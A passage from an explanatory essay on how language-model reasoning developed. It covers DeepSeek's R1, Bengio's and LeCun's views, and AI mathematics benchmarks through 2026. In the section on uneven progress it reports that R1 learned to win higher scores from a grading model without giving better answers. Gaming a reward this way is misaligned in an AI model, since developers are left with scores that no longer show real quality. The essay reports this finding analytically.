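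Voting still helped R1, raising its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. But worked examples, the technique that started this line of research, consistently made its performance worse, and DeepSeek advises users to describe the problem without them.

Guo and colleagues also tried tree search, and in the first version of their paper they listed it among the attempts that had not worked well for them. A possible reason is that tree search depends on predicting how an unfinished response will turn out, which they describe elsewhere in their account as difficult for long chains of thought. They chose a training method that needs no network for making such predictions partly because of this difficulty. A model that revises its work may later contradict what it wrote at the start, so a bad beginning need not lead to a bad answer. In the Game of 24, a wrong first operation ruins the solution, so it makes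 sense to discard it. But when the model can notice the error and recover, discarding the attempt may lose a correct answer.

### What Bengio made of o1

Bengio (2024) again uses the distinction between System 1 and System 2 in *AI can learn to think before it speaks*, published in the *Financial Times* in November 2024. He treats chain-of-thought prompting as an early advance and o1 as an extension of it, because OpenAI had trained o1 to use a very long chain of thought well. In light of the new models, he and many of his colleagues thought there was a chance that AI was "on the brink of bridging the gap to human-level reasoning."

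His example is the AIME, on which he gives scores of 13% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1. These scores appear to come from voting over 64 samples, which raises both somewhat, but the gap is almost as large with single answers.

Bengio still saw long-term planning as an important weakness. It had not been achieved, he wrote, and o1 struggled with more complex planning tasks, so developers had more work to do before AI could pursue goals autonomously. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses a network's estimates of which moves are good to guide a search over possible sequences. That approach worked within a single game, but he was unsure how to combine it with the broad knowledge of a language model. He also thought models with better programming skills might speed up AI research, and that human-level AI might then come sooner than people anticipated.

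He was right in 2023 that better reasoning might come within a few years, but it did not come from the research he was counting on. He and Hu had wanted to separate a compact model of the world from the network that draws inferences from it. OpenAI and DeepSeek instead kept a single network and trained it to make better use of the text it generates.

### LeCun's case for a different architecture

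Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, still thinks language models are the wrong foundation. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that System 2 requires a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. With such a model, a system can search for actions that lead to a goal, even in a situation it has never encountered. People do something like this when they picture how to turn a sofa to fit it through a narrow door before lifting it.

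LeCun's proposed alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but no system can do this for every possible next frame of a video, because frames contain too much unpredictable detail. JEPA therefore learns an abstract description that leaves out that detail, and predicts the description instead of the frame. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict pressure without tracking individual molecules.

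He adds that a "pure" language model does no search. He accepts that some systems reason by search, but doesn't count them as pure language models because one network generates candidates and a separate one rates them. This fairly describes many scaffolds, but not R1-Zero, which has no separate rater when it answers a question. It produces one token after another like any language model, and its alternatives, checks and changes of direction all appear in the same stream of text.

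LeCun also objects that experts have to supply answers for training, that people can ask endless questions, and that a model fails on the ones nobody prepared it for. This objection is weaker against reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek needed questions with checkable answers, but nobody had to write out the solutions, and the skill carried over to contests held later. His argument about the physical world is stronger. Scores on mathematics and programming are no evidence that a model can predict what happens when someone tips a glass, and LeCun thinks current systems are far behind animals in understanding the physical world and in planning.

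Bengio no longer agrees with LeCun about how much has to change. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he describes a design meant to make AI honest. A network would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and how far to trust that estimate, and it would look for causal explanations of what people have said. Causality and uncertainty were both on his 2023 list of missing abilities, but he says the design is very close to current models and can reuse their tools, with a different training objective and differently labelled data.

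### What reasoning models could do by late 2026

School and competition mathematics no longer separate the best models. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reported a contest at MIT in which eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists spent four and a half hours on 23 very hard questions. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini beat the average team, but not all the teams' correct answers combined. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham wrote an obituary for the classic reasoning benchmark, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. He argued that a test that models still find hard must give up at least one of four features: being text-only, being short, being easy to grade, and being one on which human experts do better.

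Models have since moved on to unsolved problems. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts that month by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

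The planning weakness that Bengio saw in o1 has also shrunk. Models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which requires following a plan over many steps.

They still do worse where the work is long, varied or hard to grade. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports a score of 41.3% for that model. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%, but most of the projects still fell short. Models are also weak at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

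This unevenness is roughly what one would expect from the training. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because they were hard to check automatically. For general helpfulness, it used a second model to grade the responses, and found that R1 could learn to get higher scores without giving better answers. During one run, the scores kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell. Guo and colleagues therefore limited this kind of training to a few hundred rounds. Programs that check formal proofs have since made it possible to check much of mathematics automatically, but no such program exists for research proposals or design work.

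### Whether reasoning was bolted on

Yao and colleagues added search to a finished model from outside, and Herd expected scripts like AutoGPT to supply what GPT-4 lacked. If "bolted on" means adding an outer program in this way, the phrase fits the scaffolds of 2023 but not o1 or R1. DeepSeek changed R1's weights, after which the model could try alternatives or go back without an outer program.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without a new architecture, and the additional training was small by industry standards. It took 512 chips a little over eight days, at a rental cost of about $202,000. That figure covers only this last stage of training and leaves out the base model, earlier experiments and salaries.

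The results of reinforcement learning also depended on the model it started from. When Guo and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model similar reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, far below R1-Zero. When they instead trained the same base model on 800,000 examples produced largely with R1's help, it scored 72.6%. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on those examples scored 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score. Small models could evidently produce useful long chains of thought after training on enough examples, but reinforcement learning alone did not bring the 32-billion-parameter model to the same level.

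Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute bring it out. Their results fit this conclusion, but they would look much the same if training had combined simpler skills into new ones. The dispute over pass@k is about which explanation is right. Either way, the prompting methods of 2023 could not have got R1's performance out of DeepSeek's base model with a reasonable amount of compute, if GPT-4o's small gain from voting is a guide. People who expected rapid progress were right about the speed, but most of them underestimated how much of that progress would come from training.
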